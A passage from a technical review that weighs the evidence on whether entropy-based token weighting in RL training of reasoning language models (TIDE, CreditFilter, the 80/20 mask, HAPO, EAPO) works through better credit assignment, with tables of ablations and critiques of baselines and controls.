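Zhang and colleagues tested TIDE's score, which multiplies entropy by the model's deviation from a reference model, against two sets of token-level labels. They used 500 correct responses (412,000 tokens) from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. For the first set, a judge model of about 72 billion parameters marked substitutions, deductions and case splits. For the second, they masked or resampled a token and had the model regenerate the rest of the response, eight times per token. A token counted as pivotal if this changed the outcome.

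| Score | Precision in the top 10% | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Attention | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Deviation alone | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Deviation times entropy | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen pivotal token scores higher than a randomly chosen other token. The combined score's AUROC of 0.80 is much better than chance, and better than that of the deviation alone. But the table has no row for entropy alone, so the comparison doesn't show whether entropy accounts for nearly all of the 0.80 or each signal adds something.

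The recall figures are also inconsistent with the rest of the table. Random selection has a precision of 0.15, so 150 of every 1,000 tokens are pivotal, and its recall of 0.10 implies that each method selects 100 of the 1,000. With a precision of 0.72, the combined score finds 72 pivotal tokens, which is a recall of 0.48, but the table reports 0.69. Even a method that selected only pivotal tokens would have a recall of 0.67, because it would find 100 of the 150. The recall figures for attention and deviation are too high by about the same factor. The paper's description of the protocol doesn't mention another cut-off that would explain the difference.

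One of the paper's examples is also inconsistent with the paper's formula. A token with a deviation of 0.81 and a normalised entropy of 0.62 gets a score of 0.50. At the standard setting, its weight could be at most 2.7 times the average for the response, but the paper gives 6.4. These discrepancies make the exact figures hard to rely on, even though AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off.

The labels are also doubtful measures of contribution. The average response has 824 tokens, so about 124 of them would be pivotal. The contributions in a correct response add up to at most 1, so the pivotal tokens average no more than 0.008 each, unless negative contributions from other tokens offset some of theirs. Most of these tokens therefore can't have decided the outcome in the sense of $\delta$.

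The redrawing test can produce so many pivotal tokens because, as described, it has no control that keeps the token and redraws only the text after it. If a token has no effect and the model succeeds 90% of the time from that point, there is still a 57% chance that at least one of eight new attempts will fail because of later mistakes. The published protocol doesn't specify how many of the eight attempts must fail, or how to combine the test results and the judge's labels into one label.

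Zhang and colleagues also changed the 5% of tokens with the highest weights, and accuracy fell by 17.6 points. Changing a random 5% lowered it by 3.2 points. The highest-weighted tokens clearly matter more than random ones, but many random tokens are near-certain. Changing uncertain tokens might have a large effect whatever their deviation. Comparing the highest-weighted tokens with others of equal entropy would show whether the deviation helps.

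### Importance ratios and replayed value

Cheng and colleagues' work on cancellation comes closest to testing importance ratios against replay. They ran one GRPO update and called a token boosted if its log probability rose and suppressed if it fell. A boosted token therefore has an importance ratio above 1 after the update. They sampled equal numbers of both kinds from successful and failed responses, then generated 256 continuations from just before each token and 256 from just after it.

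The measure is the contribution $\delta$ divided by $1 - \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$, which equals the difference in expected success between the sampled token and the average alternative. Boosted tokens scored higher on this measure on average than suppressed ones, in both successful and failed responses. A token can be boosted even in a failed response, so the change in its probability contains information that the response advantage alone does not.

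That information comes from the rewards in the batch. Cheng and colleagues found that the gap between boosted and suppressed tokens grew when they increased the batch from 16 to 96 prompts, took more responses per prompt, or repeated updates on the same batch. The gap shrank, and sometimes reversed, when nearly all responses succeeded or nearly all failed. The ratio therefore reflects how well a particular batch separated good choices from bad ones, as one would expect if it mainly records the credit that earlier updates assigned.

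The gap also depended on entropy. Cheng and colleagues sorted the tokens by entropy and calculated the average gap for the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. This average was largest for about the top 40%. Including moderately uncertain tokens therefore raised the average, so some of them had larger gaps than the most uncertain ones.

This is consistent with the high forking values that Zhao and colleagues found among the most uncertain tokens. A large forking value means the options at a position lead to different success rates, whereas a large gap means the update raised the probability of the better options and lowered that of the worse ones. An update can therefore get many choices wrong at positions where the choice matters a lot. Dividing by $1 - \pi$ also removes the penalty that $\delta$ gives to tokens the model would almost certainly have written anyway.

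The evidence is limited to averages over many tokens. With a 50% success rate and 256 continuations per arm, the estimated difference for a single token has a standard error of 0.044. Dividing by one minus the token's probability multiplies this error by 100 for a token with probability 0.99, so individual estimates for confident tokens are too noisy to be meaningful. The main comparison also uses only whether the importance ratio is above or below 1. None of these studies correlates the size of a token's ratio with its contribution measured by replay, so it is unclear whether a token with a ratio of 1.2 is more important than one with a ratio of 1.05.

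### The average entropy of a passage

In *ExTra*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that partial solutions (prefixes) with lower average entropy were more likely to succeed, which seems to point the other way. They took 22 difficult problems that Qwen3-1.7B sometimes solved and sometimes failed, cut its responses at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their steps, and sampled 16 continuations from each of 600 prefixes. The rank correlation between a prefix's mean entropy and its success rate was −0.229 within a problem and −0.141 across all problems together.

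The within-problem correlation was the strongest among the 21 measures that Hu and colleagues tried. None of the measures that used the correct answer had a within-problem correlation above 0.1 in absolute size. The strongest correlation had a p-value of 0.002, or 0.042 after multiplying by 21 to correct for the number of measures. Even the corrected value may be too low, because several prefixes can come from the same response, which makes them not independent.

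A correlation of −0.229 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank. Noise in the success rates probably weakens the measured correlation, since a rate estimated from 16 continuations has a standard error of up to 0.125. A weak correlation can still be enough for the method, which only needs to choose a better prefix than a random one from which to resume a failed problem.

The result is weak evidence about whether an uncertain token deserves more credit, because it concerns the value of a whole prefix rather than the contribution of its last token. All prefixes of one problem start from the same $V_1$, so a prefix's value reflects the total contribution of its tokens. The correlation therefore means that passages with more uncertainty tended to have lowered the chance of success, perhaps because the model becomes uncertain after a mistake. An uncertain position inside such a passage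 could still have a large forking value, because one option there might lead to a correction.

*ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied models that reason about both images and text. Correct responses contained fewer uncertain passages than wrong ones on easy problems, but more on hard problems. The correct responses to hard problems were also longer, which left room for more uncertain passages, so uncertainty may not be what made them correct.

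They measured uncertainty by averaging entropy over a window of $w$ consecutive tokens:

$$\bar H_{t:w} = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{u=t}^{t+w-1} H_u$$

Entropy measured over windows of four to eight tokens identified "reasoning-critical" tokens with a higher F1 score (which combines precision and recall) than single-token entropy. Chen and colleagues explain that single-token entropy is often high at punctuation and interchangeable words, whereas uncertainty at a real choice between approaches should last for several tokens. Windows of 16 to 32 tokens did worse because they include too many low-entropy tokens.

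Averaging entropy over a window can also obscure a decisive choice. An even choice between two methods has an entropy of 0.69 nats, but if the next three tokens are certain, the four-token average is only 0.17. Four tokens of mildly uncertain wording, at 0.3 nats each, would rank higher. The window also includes tokens that come after the choice, so using the average as a training weight could change the direction of the average update. Chen and colleagues use it to decide where to branch into additional responses, and this problem doesn't arise in the same way there.

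### Where training changes the model

Another way to find important tokens is to compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, does this for Qwen2.5-32B and two trained versions of it. It measures how much the trained and original models' next-token probabilities differ at every prefix of the trained models' responses to AIME problems. There was almost no difference at more than 83% of positions for the model trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for the SimpleRL model, which was trained with GRPO.

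Entropy only partly predicted which positions changed. Most unchanged positions had low entropy, but DAPO changed both confident and uncertain positions, while SimpleRL changed mostly uncertain ones. The clipping limit appears to explain some of this difference. In a comparison on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 spread the changes over more positions, including more where the original model was confident. So where the probabilities change depends on the training rule as well as on which tokens matter.

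Word type was also an unreliable guide. "The" was among the most common words at positions with large changes, but most of its occurrences were at positions that barely changed.

The researchers tested whether the changed positions mattered by mixing the two models during generation. Letting the trained model choose a small fraction of the tokens in a response otherwise written by the original model gradually raised accuracy to the trained model's level. Accuracy fell to the original level when the original model chose a similarly small fraction of the trained model's response.

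The gain is expected to come from positions where the models differ, since two models with the same probabilities everywhere would have the same accuracy. The small number of substitutions needed is more informative. But *Sparse but Critical* tests substitutions in sets, so it doesn't show which ones helped. Some may be irrelevant, and others may matter only in combination.

A substitution also measures a different quantity from $\delta$. In the earlier example, the habitual mistake contributes only −0.016 under the original policy, but having the trained model write the alternative would raise the chance of success by 0.8. The experiment is good evidence that a few changed decisions can account for the benefit of training, but it doesn't show that anyone could have found those decisions beforehand from entropy or from the original model's contributions.

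### Which tokens are worth keeping

If entropy identifies the important parts of a response, it should also help to choose which parts to keep when shortening it. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* tested this on six open models from three families. The researchers kept either the sentences with the highest average entropy, those with the lowest, or a random selection, then gave the shortened text back to the model and asked for the answer. They measured the share of the original accuracy that remained and averaged it over all degrees of shortening.

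On AIME 2025, keeping the high-entropy sentences did worse than random selection for all six models, by 0.056 to 0.082. Results for keeping the low-entropy sentences ranged from 0.129 worse than random to 0.011 better. On logic puzzles, high-entropy selection was below random for every model, and low-entropy selection was below it for five of the six. The random comparison matters because the model retains accuracy after almost any moderate shortening, and that accuracy could otherwise be credited to entropy.

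On mathematics problems, keeping individual low-entropy tokens usually worked better than keeping a random selection, but it had no advantage on other tasks. This is probably because mathematical answers depend on numbers, which tend to have low entropy since the model has few digits to choose from.

A list of isolated numbers is hard for a model to read, so the researchers also restored the internal activations that each kept token had in the full response. With this change, keeping 10% to 20% of the tokens, all of them numbers, nearly recovered the original accuracy on AIME 2025. On MATH-500, keeping low-entropy tokens other than numbers did worse than random selection. The apparent benefit of low entropy in mathematics thus came from the numbers. On science questions, all the methods did about as well as random selection.

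This is evidence against using entropy to choose which text the model rereads, but only indirect evidence about credit. A number needed for the answer can still contribute almost nothing, for example if the model always gets it right. Conversely, a word that determined the method may be unnecessary later, once the resulting calculation is in the text.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The algebra problem shows how much the result depends on the reference. The table lists what several of the studies would measure for each token in the correct response ("So", "factor", right digit).

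| Quantity | "So" | "factor" | Right digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Contribution δ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Forking value (Zhao and colleagues) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Gain over the average alternative (Cheng and colleagues) | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Chance of failure after redrawing the token and the rest (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Success rate of the prefix ending in the token (Hu and colleagues) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |

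The forking value and $\delta$ rank "factor" first. The gain over the average alternative ranks the digit first because it doesn't account for how rarely the model would write a wrong digit. The success rate of the prefix also ranks the digit first, because it includes all of the gain already made at "factor".

The tokens rank the same by chance of failure after redrawing as they do by entropy, with "So" and "factor" tied and the digit last. Entropy could therefore agree perfectly with labels based on this test and still not distinguish a choice of wording from a choice of method.

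The next table collects the comparisons.

| Proxy | Study and model | Sample | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy rank within a response | Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 800 responses, 16 rank bands | Forking value from replay | Top 20% hold 62% of it in correct responses and 82% in wrong ones |
| Deviation times entropy | Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 412,000 tokens in 500 correct responses | Labels from a judge and from redrawing | AUROC 0.80, against 0.68 for deviation and 0.62 for attention; entropy alone not scored |
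| Importance ratio above or below 1 after an update | Cheng and colleagues, Qwen models of 1.7B to 7B | Equal numbers of boosted and suppressed tokens | Gain over alternatives from replay, 256 continuations per arm | Boosted tokens higher on average; gap largest for the top 40% by entropy |
| Mean entropy of a prefix | Hu and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 600 prefixes from 22 problems | Success rate from replay, 16 continuations each | Rank correlation −0.229 within problems |
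| Entropy averaged over 4 to 8 tokens | Chen and colleagues, multimodal models | Reasoning responses | Tokens labelled "reasoning-critical" | Higher F1 than single-token entropy |
| Difference from the original model | *Sparse but Critical*, Qwen2.5-32B | AIME responses, 32 per problem | Accuracy after swapping token choices | A small share of swaps recovers or removes the training gain |
| Average entropy of a sentence | *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection*, six models | Eight responses per problem | Accuracy with a shortened chain | No consistent advantage over random selection |

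Only the studies in the first, third and fourth rows estimate success by sampling continuations from chosen prefixes, and all of them use mathematics problems. Their models have at most 8 billion parameters, except in small checks by Zhao and colleagues on 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. The agreement could differ in larger models, or in work such as programming and web research, where many decisions depend on results from outside the text.

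## Whether the training gains come from better credit

Several methods that give uncertain tokens more weight train better models than GRPO or DAPO. These methods may work by assigning credit more accurately, since uncertain tokens have higher forking values on average. But changing the token weights also affects how uncertain the model remains, how far each update moves it and how much each response counts. Any of these effects could raise accuracy even if the weights were unrelated to each token's contribution.

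### Training on the most uncertain fifth

In June 2025, Wang and colleagues tested the 80/20 mask on three Qwen3 base models. They trained each model twice on mathematics with DAPO, once on all tokens and once on only the 20% with the highest entropy in each batch. Each cell of the table gives the all-token result first and the masked result second, with accuracy averaged over 16 responses per problem.

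| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 33.3 → 34.6 | 25.4 → 26.3 | 53.7 → 54.2 | 4,022 → 5,508 |
| 14B | 45.2 → 50.4 | 38.1 → 42.9 | 61.4 → 64.4 | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| 32B | 55.8 → 63.5 | 45.6 → 56.7 | 66.6 → 70.7 | 5,849 → 7,227 |

The gain grew with model size. The largest model gained only 0.5 points on MATH500, and about three quarters of its average gain came from the two AIME contests. The masked version also did better on a programming benchmark, although the training problems were mostly mathematical. When Wang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on only the other 80% of tokens, its accuracy fell far below the all-token run's. They conclude that uncertain tokens produce nearly all the benefit of training.

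The result for the smallest model is weaker evidence than it looks. The mask probably removes much less than 80% of the update, as explained earlier. Matching full training with a fifth of the tokens is also evidence of better credit only if a random fifth would do worse, which the comparison didn't test. The larger models' gains are more interesting, because a random fifth probably wouldn't beat full training.

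### Successes and failures separately

In April 2026, He and colleagues sorted tokens into four groups, by whether the response succeeded and whether the token's entropy was above average (uncertain) or below average (confident). They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on one group at a time and tested it on AIME 2024. When trained on the confident tokens of successful responses, the model took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same avg@32 as when trained on the uncertain ones, and its pass@32 was 12% lower. Its entropy also collapsed, and with 256 attempts per problem it did worse than the untrained model. In failed responses, too, the model learned faster from the uncertain tokens.

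These runs show that updates at confident and uncertain positions have different effects, but they don't isolate the effect of credit. A run trained only on successful responses has no failed ones to cancel the updates that both kinds share. The entropy collapse could also explain the lower pass@32, even if the tokens contributed equally.

HAPO, which keeps all four groups, averaged 48.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.8% for GRPO and 47.2% for DAPO. The gain over GRPO is surprisingly large for a rule that changes no advantage by more than 10%. Switching off the adjustment for one group at a time lowered the score by 0.5 to 1.4 points, and the most important adjustment was the extra penalty on uncertain tokens in failed responses.

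Yeo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about that penalty. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each of the nine combinations of three preferences for successes and three for failures. The table gives each combination's average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks.

| Larger rewards in successes go to | Larger penalties on confident tokens | Equal penalties | Larger penalties on uncertain tokens |
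|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain tokens | 31.0 | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| All tokens equally | 26.1 | 24.5 | 22.9 |
| Confident tokens | 24.0 | 23.1 | 22.6 |

Penalising uncertain tokens more heavily lowered accuracy in every row. EAPO, the combination at the top left, gained 6.5 points over equal weights, although its two parts gained only 2.2 and 1.6 points separately.

Yeo and colleagues also retrained the earlier methods on four models. HAPO's average stayed within one point of GRPO's on all four. The 80/20 mask was within half a point of GRPO on three and scored 2.9 points higher on the fourth, Qwen3-8B-Base. Researchers may tune a competitor's method less carefully than their own, so these reruns don't refute the original results, but they suggest the gains depend a lot on the rest of the training setup.

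### How large a difference has to be

AIME has 30 problems a year, so the 32-billion-parameter model's gain of 7.7 points on AIME 2024 amounts to 2.3 problems. Averaging over many responses also doesn't remove the differences between training runs. Zhao and colleagues measured these differences by training Qwen3-8B-Base three times with CreditFilter and three times with DAPO, changing only the order of the training problems between runs.

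| Benchmark | CreditFilter (mean ± standard deviation) | DAPO | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 86.0 ± 2.5 | 78.3 ± 10.7 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.6 ± 4.2 | 22.1 ± 5.0 | 10.5 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.8 ± 3.5 | 16.7 ± 3.2 | 9.1 | 2.7 |

The last column is calculated from the standard deviations and is rough because each method has only three runs. The AIME gains are about three times their standard error, but the MATH500 gain could easily be due to chance. With a single run per method, the difference on AIME 2024 would have a standard deviation of 6.5 points. Most ablations in this literature are single runs, so a gain of three or four points on AIME is weak evidence by itself.

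Zhang and colleagues averaged three training runs of a 32-billion-parameter model and reported 95% intervals. On AIME 2024, TIDE scored 60.0 ± 3.1 and DAPO 50.0 ± 3.6. On AIME 2025, the scores were 46.0 ± 3.0 and 38.0 ± 3.4. These intervals seem to cover the randomness of the responses but not the choice of problems. TIDE's pass@32 on AIME 2024 was 87%, so the model never solved about four of the 30 problems. Even if it solved the others equally often, an interval for its AIME 2024 score that also allowed for a different draw of 30 similar problems would be at least ±8 points.

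Part of that uncertainty cancels when two methods are tested on the same problems, so it's fairly clear that TIDE did better than DAPO on these contests. The size of its advantage on other problems is less certain. On four other mathematics benchmarks, it led by 1.6 to 2.8 points.

### Random weights

A random control assigns weights of similar strength to tokens at random. Zhang and colleagues ran one on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, changing only where the weights came from.

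| Source of the weights | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 36 | 18 |
| Random, with the same variance as TIDE's | 36 | 18 |
| Position or length | 37 | 18 |
| Log ratio of the sampled token | 39 | 20 |
| Entropy | 39 | 20 |
| Deviation from the reference model | 40 | 21 |
| High-entropy weighting, similar to the 80/20 mask | 41 | 22 |
| Deviation times entropy (TIDE) | 43 | 24 |

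GRPO scored 22% on AIME 2024 with this model, 21 points below TIDE. Other changes to training, including dropping the KL penalty, therefore account for 14 of those points, and the token weights account for 7. Entropy alone accounts for 3 of those 7 points, which is less than one problem. The table gives no confidence intervals, but the ranking is nearly the same on both contests.

The random control is also weaker than it sounds. TIDE's published formula should put most weights very close to 1, so random weights with the same variance would hardly differ from equal weights.

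In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a much harsher control on Qwen3-8B-Base. They trained on a random 20% of tokens and divided the loss by the number of tokens kept, which amounts to giving each token a weight of either 0 or 5. The ± values summarise repeated runs.

| Tokens in the update | AIME | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.8 ± 0.9 | 34.2 ± 1.1 | 25.7 ± 1.4 | 71.8 ± 1.3 | 34.4 ± 0.5 |
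| Random 20% | 8.1 ± 1.0 | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 22.9 ± 1.5 | 70.9 ± 1.1 | 33.7 ± 0.7 |
| High entropy only | 1.8 ± 1.3 | 33.7 ± 0.5 | 27.5 ± 1.5 | 74.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.1 |

Discarding four fifths of the tokens at random lowered the score by only 0.7 points. A random mask adds noise to the update without changing its average direction, and a batch contains so many tokens that the noise apparently does little harm. Li and colleagues found that the gradient from a random subset was closer to the full gradient than the gradients from two subsets chosen by how widely the model spread its attention. Selecting tokens by next-token entropy was no better on average than using all of them. It helped on MATH but reduced the AIME score to nearly zero, the reverse of the pattern in Wang and colleagues' larger models.

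The results of the two sets of controls conflict on whether entropy weighting beats equal weights, for several possible reasons. Zhang and colleagues found a 5-point advantage for high-entropy weighting on one contest, which is within the run-to-run variation that Zhao and colleagues measured. Zhang and colleagues also used a model specialised in mathematics, and results may differ again for a 20,000-token reasoning model. Li and colleagues turned off DAPO's filter for prompts on which all responses succeed or all fail, used groups of eight responses and drew on easier training problems. Their result for 8-billion-parameter models is consistent with that of Wang and colleagues, whose mask gained only half a point at that size.

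Random selection has matched the mean accuracy of a targeted rule in another setting too. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested Clip-Cov, a method that removes a few tokens with both high probability and high advantage because these reduce entropy the most. It averaged 44.96% on five mathematics benchmarks, while removing the same share of tokens at random from those with positive advantages gave 44.88%. But GRPO with the same number of updates per batch scored 44.99%, so Clip-Cov produced no gain in mean accuracy that its choice of tokens could explain. Clip-Cov did better in pass@64, scoring 75.8% against 73.1% for random removal and 71.3% for GRPO.

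### CreditFilter with its parts changed

Zhao and colleagues' ablations are the most detailed test of whether the order of the tokens matters. Each row in the table is one training run, and all runs use the same order of problems. "Damping" means that CreditFilter gives less credit for successes on problems the model usually solves.

| Training rule | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
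| DAPO | 83.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 |
| DAPO with damping | 71.3 | 16.8 | 13.8 |
| CreditFilter | 87.6 | 33.8 | 27.7 |
| CreditFilter without damping | 79.2 | 30.4 | 22.8 |
| Random order within each response | 84.9 | 25.5 | 21.7 |
| Reversed order | 69.4 | 17.6 | 11.9 |
| Order by entropy across the batch | 82.6 | 26.4 | 19.4 |
| Window twice as wide | 72.2 | 21.8 | 19.0 |
| Equal weights for the top 20% of each response, 0 for the rest | 85.4 | 38.0 | 28.0 |

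Assigning the weights in random order gained 1 to 4 points over DAPO, while CreditFilter gained 5 to 10. Zhao and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from the entropy order. This is the best evidence so far that it matters which tokens get the weight, since the random run used the same set of weights and gave each response the same total.

But the conclusion depends on the baseline. CreditFilter includes damping, so one could also compare it with DAPO plus damping. Against that run, the random order gains 13.6, 8.7 and 7.9 points on the three benchmarks, and the entropy order adds 2.7, 8.3 and 6.0 more. By this comparison, half or more of the improvement comes from weights that carry no information about the tokens. These are single runs, though, and DAPO's MATH500 score varies so much that the run with damping may have scored low by chance.

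### Preserved entropy and exploration

Because reinforcing confident tokens tends to reduce entropy, weighting them less could help by keeping the model's responses varied, whatever those tokens contributed.

Several results fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues tried training on different shares of tokens and found that 20% kept entropy highest, while training on the confident 80% lowered it sharply. With CreditFilter's order reversed, entropy fell to 0.01 nats. Jin and colleagues weighted all tokens equally and kept a 7-billion-parameter model's entropy near its starting level by adjusting an entropy bonus during training. Its accuracy rose from 31.4% to 34.0% on AIME 2024 and from 14.9% to 18.7% on AIME 2025, though they used the 2025 contest to choose checkpoints. These gains are about the same size as those from entropy weights in the TIDE comparison, which used the same base model.

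But high entropy isn't enough for high accuracy. Jin and colleagues found only weak correlations between entropy and mean accuracy on mathematics, from −0.29 to 0.12 across five benchmarks. In their comparison, Cheng and colleagues' capped entropy bonus had the highest average accuracy, 45.5%, even though the model's entropy had collapsed to 0.017 nats. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, DAPO's entropy stayed above 3 nats late in training, but it still did worse than CreditFilter, whose entropy mostly stayed between 0.7 and 2.2 nats.

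Exploration may also help by making responses longer. The 80/20 mask made responses 24% to 61% longer, and CreditFilter trained on 2.1 times as many tokens as DAPO in the same number of steps. Length doesn't explain all of the gains, since the 8-billion-parameter model in the first table produced responses 37% longer but improved very little. CreditFilter also stayed ahead of DAPO when both had trained on the same number of tokens, and Yeo and colleagues could not close the gap to EAPO by making the other models continue for longer.

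To separate exploration from credit, one could train with equal token weights and adjust an entropy bonus so that the model's entropy matches that of the weighted run throughout training. If accuracy still differed, preserved entropy alone could not explain the gains.

### Larger steps

The same change in parameters can move the policy by very different amounts. If an update shifts the raw score of a token with probability $p$ by a small amount $\Delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new next-token distributions is approximately

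$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\Delta^2$$

With a shift of 0.1, this is 0.00125 for a token with probability 0.5 and 0.000005 for one with probability 0.999, a 250-fold difference. Giving uncertain tokens more weight may therefore act like raising the policy's learning rate, even if Adam keeps the parameter changes about the same size.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by training for five more steps from each of three checkpoints of a CreditFilter run, with either the entropy window or equal weights. The window moved the policy 1.4 to 2.3 times as far in KL divergence as equal weights did, but moved the parameters no further. From a late DAPO checkpoint, however, it moved the policy only 0.86 times as far.

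A method that moves the policy further per step can look better after a fixed number of steps just because the baseline's learning rate was too low. Some evidence suggests that larger steps alone wouldn't be enough. When Jin and colleagues made four updates per batch instead of one, the training reward rose by about 0.1, but average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks rose only from 44.1% to 45.0%, and pass@64 fell from 74.4% to 71.3%. But making more updates per batch is not the same as making larger updates at uncertain positions. A better control, which none of the comparisons described here included, would tune the learning rate of the equal-weight run until both runs moved the policy equally far per step.

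### How much each response counts

The way a masked loss is normalised can also change the result. Wang and colleagues divide the loss by the number of all tokens, including masked ones, while Li and colleagues divide by the number of tokens they keep. Adam mostly removes the resulting difference in scale, but responses that keep different shares of their tokens still have uneven influence.

Zhao and colleagues applied the 80/20 rule in two ways, using DAPO's training settings. They also ran Wang and colleagues' released training script on their own data.

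| Rule | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, all tokens | 83.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 |
| Top 20% of the whole batch | 74.1 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Top 20% of each response | 82.5 | 32.2 | 26.3 |
| Wang and colleagues' script | 82.7 | 30.2 | 23.6 |

Selecting uncertain tokens across the batch did worse than DAPO on all three benchmarks. Selecting the same share within each response gained about 8 points on both AIME contests. The released script also did well, perhaps partly because it selects tokens within smaller micro-batches, as Wang and colleagues describe, although other settings differed too. In these runs, accuracy changed by 8 to 13 points depending on which tokens were compared with each other, more than most gains that researchers attribute to better credit.

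Shuffling the mask within each response would control for this, because every response would keep the same number of tokens but entropy would no longer decide which ones. CreditFilter's random-order run applies this control to its own window. There is no equivalent run for the original mask, so the gains at 14 and 32 billion parameters might partly reflect how much weight each response received.

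### Tuning on small benchmarks

Each new method has settings to choose, and trying several on a contest of 30 problems favours whichever one happened to score well. Zhang and colleagues chose TIDE's settings on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, which they did not use for tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model still gained 6 points over equal weights, so tuning can't easily explain the whole gain. Yeo and colleagues chose EAPO's strength by how stable training was, which is a safer criterion than contest scores, but the result still depends heavily on this setting. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was 17.1% with a fourfold ratio between the largest and smallest weights, 10.7% with a twofold ratio and 10.4% with equal weights.

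A fair test would give the equal-weight baseline as many tuning runs as the new method, fix all settings, and then compare several training runs of each on a large set of new problems. Zhao and colleagues took a step in this direction by training with CreditFilter and DAPO three times each and averaging the results over three late checkpoints. However, these runs cover only one base model, and the other published methods in the comparison had one run each.

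### Two null results

Papamichalis and Ruane preregistered two training experiments, and neither found an effect. In the first, they trained two 0.5-billion-parameter models three times each with GRPO to see whether a fall in entropy came from connectives or from content tokens. Entropy changed by only −0.05 ± 0.03 nats, so there was almost no fall to attribute to either kind of token.

In the second, pass@8 was 39.6 ± 5.1% after training without an entropy bonus, 43.2 ± 8.1% with a bonus for total entropy and 38.0 ± 4.5% with a bonus for content entropy. No two scores differed significantly (p = 0.29 to 0.66). The content bonus raised total entropy more than the total-entropy bonus did, so the bonuses had some effect on the model but no detectable effect on accuracy.

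These results are weak evidence about stronger models. In the first experiment, the models solved only 3% to 9% of problems on the first attempt, so most groups produced no update for token weights to improve. The spread in pass@8 is also so wide that a gain of several points could go undetected. Papamichalis and Ruane describe a better test, with a success rate above 30% and five runs per version, but have not run it.

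### Whether closer weights train better models

If better credit caused the gains, weights closer to the measured forking values should train better models. One comparison in CreditFilter's ablations contradicts this. The double-width window matched the measured profile better than the top-20% window on correct responses (0.57 versus 0.40) and about equally well on wrong ones (0.48 versus 0.51). Yet training with the double-width window gave scores 9 to 16 points lower on every benchmark. CreditFilter's own window matched the profile best of the three, but its accuracy over three runs was close to that of the top-20% window. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training depends mainly on putting most of the weight on the most uncertain tokens, and less on matching the exact profile.

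EAPO's results also fit poorly with the idea that the gains come from better credit. In Zhao and colleagues' replays, the most uncertain 20% of tokens in wrong responses held most of the forking value. EAPO moves penalties away from those tokens, which raised accuracy from 26.7% to 31.0% when credit for successes already favoured uncertain tokens. Unless EAPO's 4-billion-parameter model differs greatly from the 8-billion one in the replays, that part of the gain came from something other than more accurate credit. Moving the penalties may have kept alternatives open or corrected habitual mistakes, which have small contributions.

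VinePPO's results with replayed continuations indicate that better credit can improve training. One could test whether better credit explains the gains from entropy weights by estimating forking values by replay on short solutions, then training two models with those estimates as weights. The first model would use the estimates as measured, and the second would use them shuffled among positions of similar entropy within each response. Both runs would then favour uncertain positions equally and give each response the same total weight. If the unshuffled weights trained a better model at the same policy entropy and the same distance moved per update, better credit would be the most likely reason.
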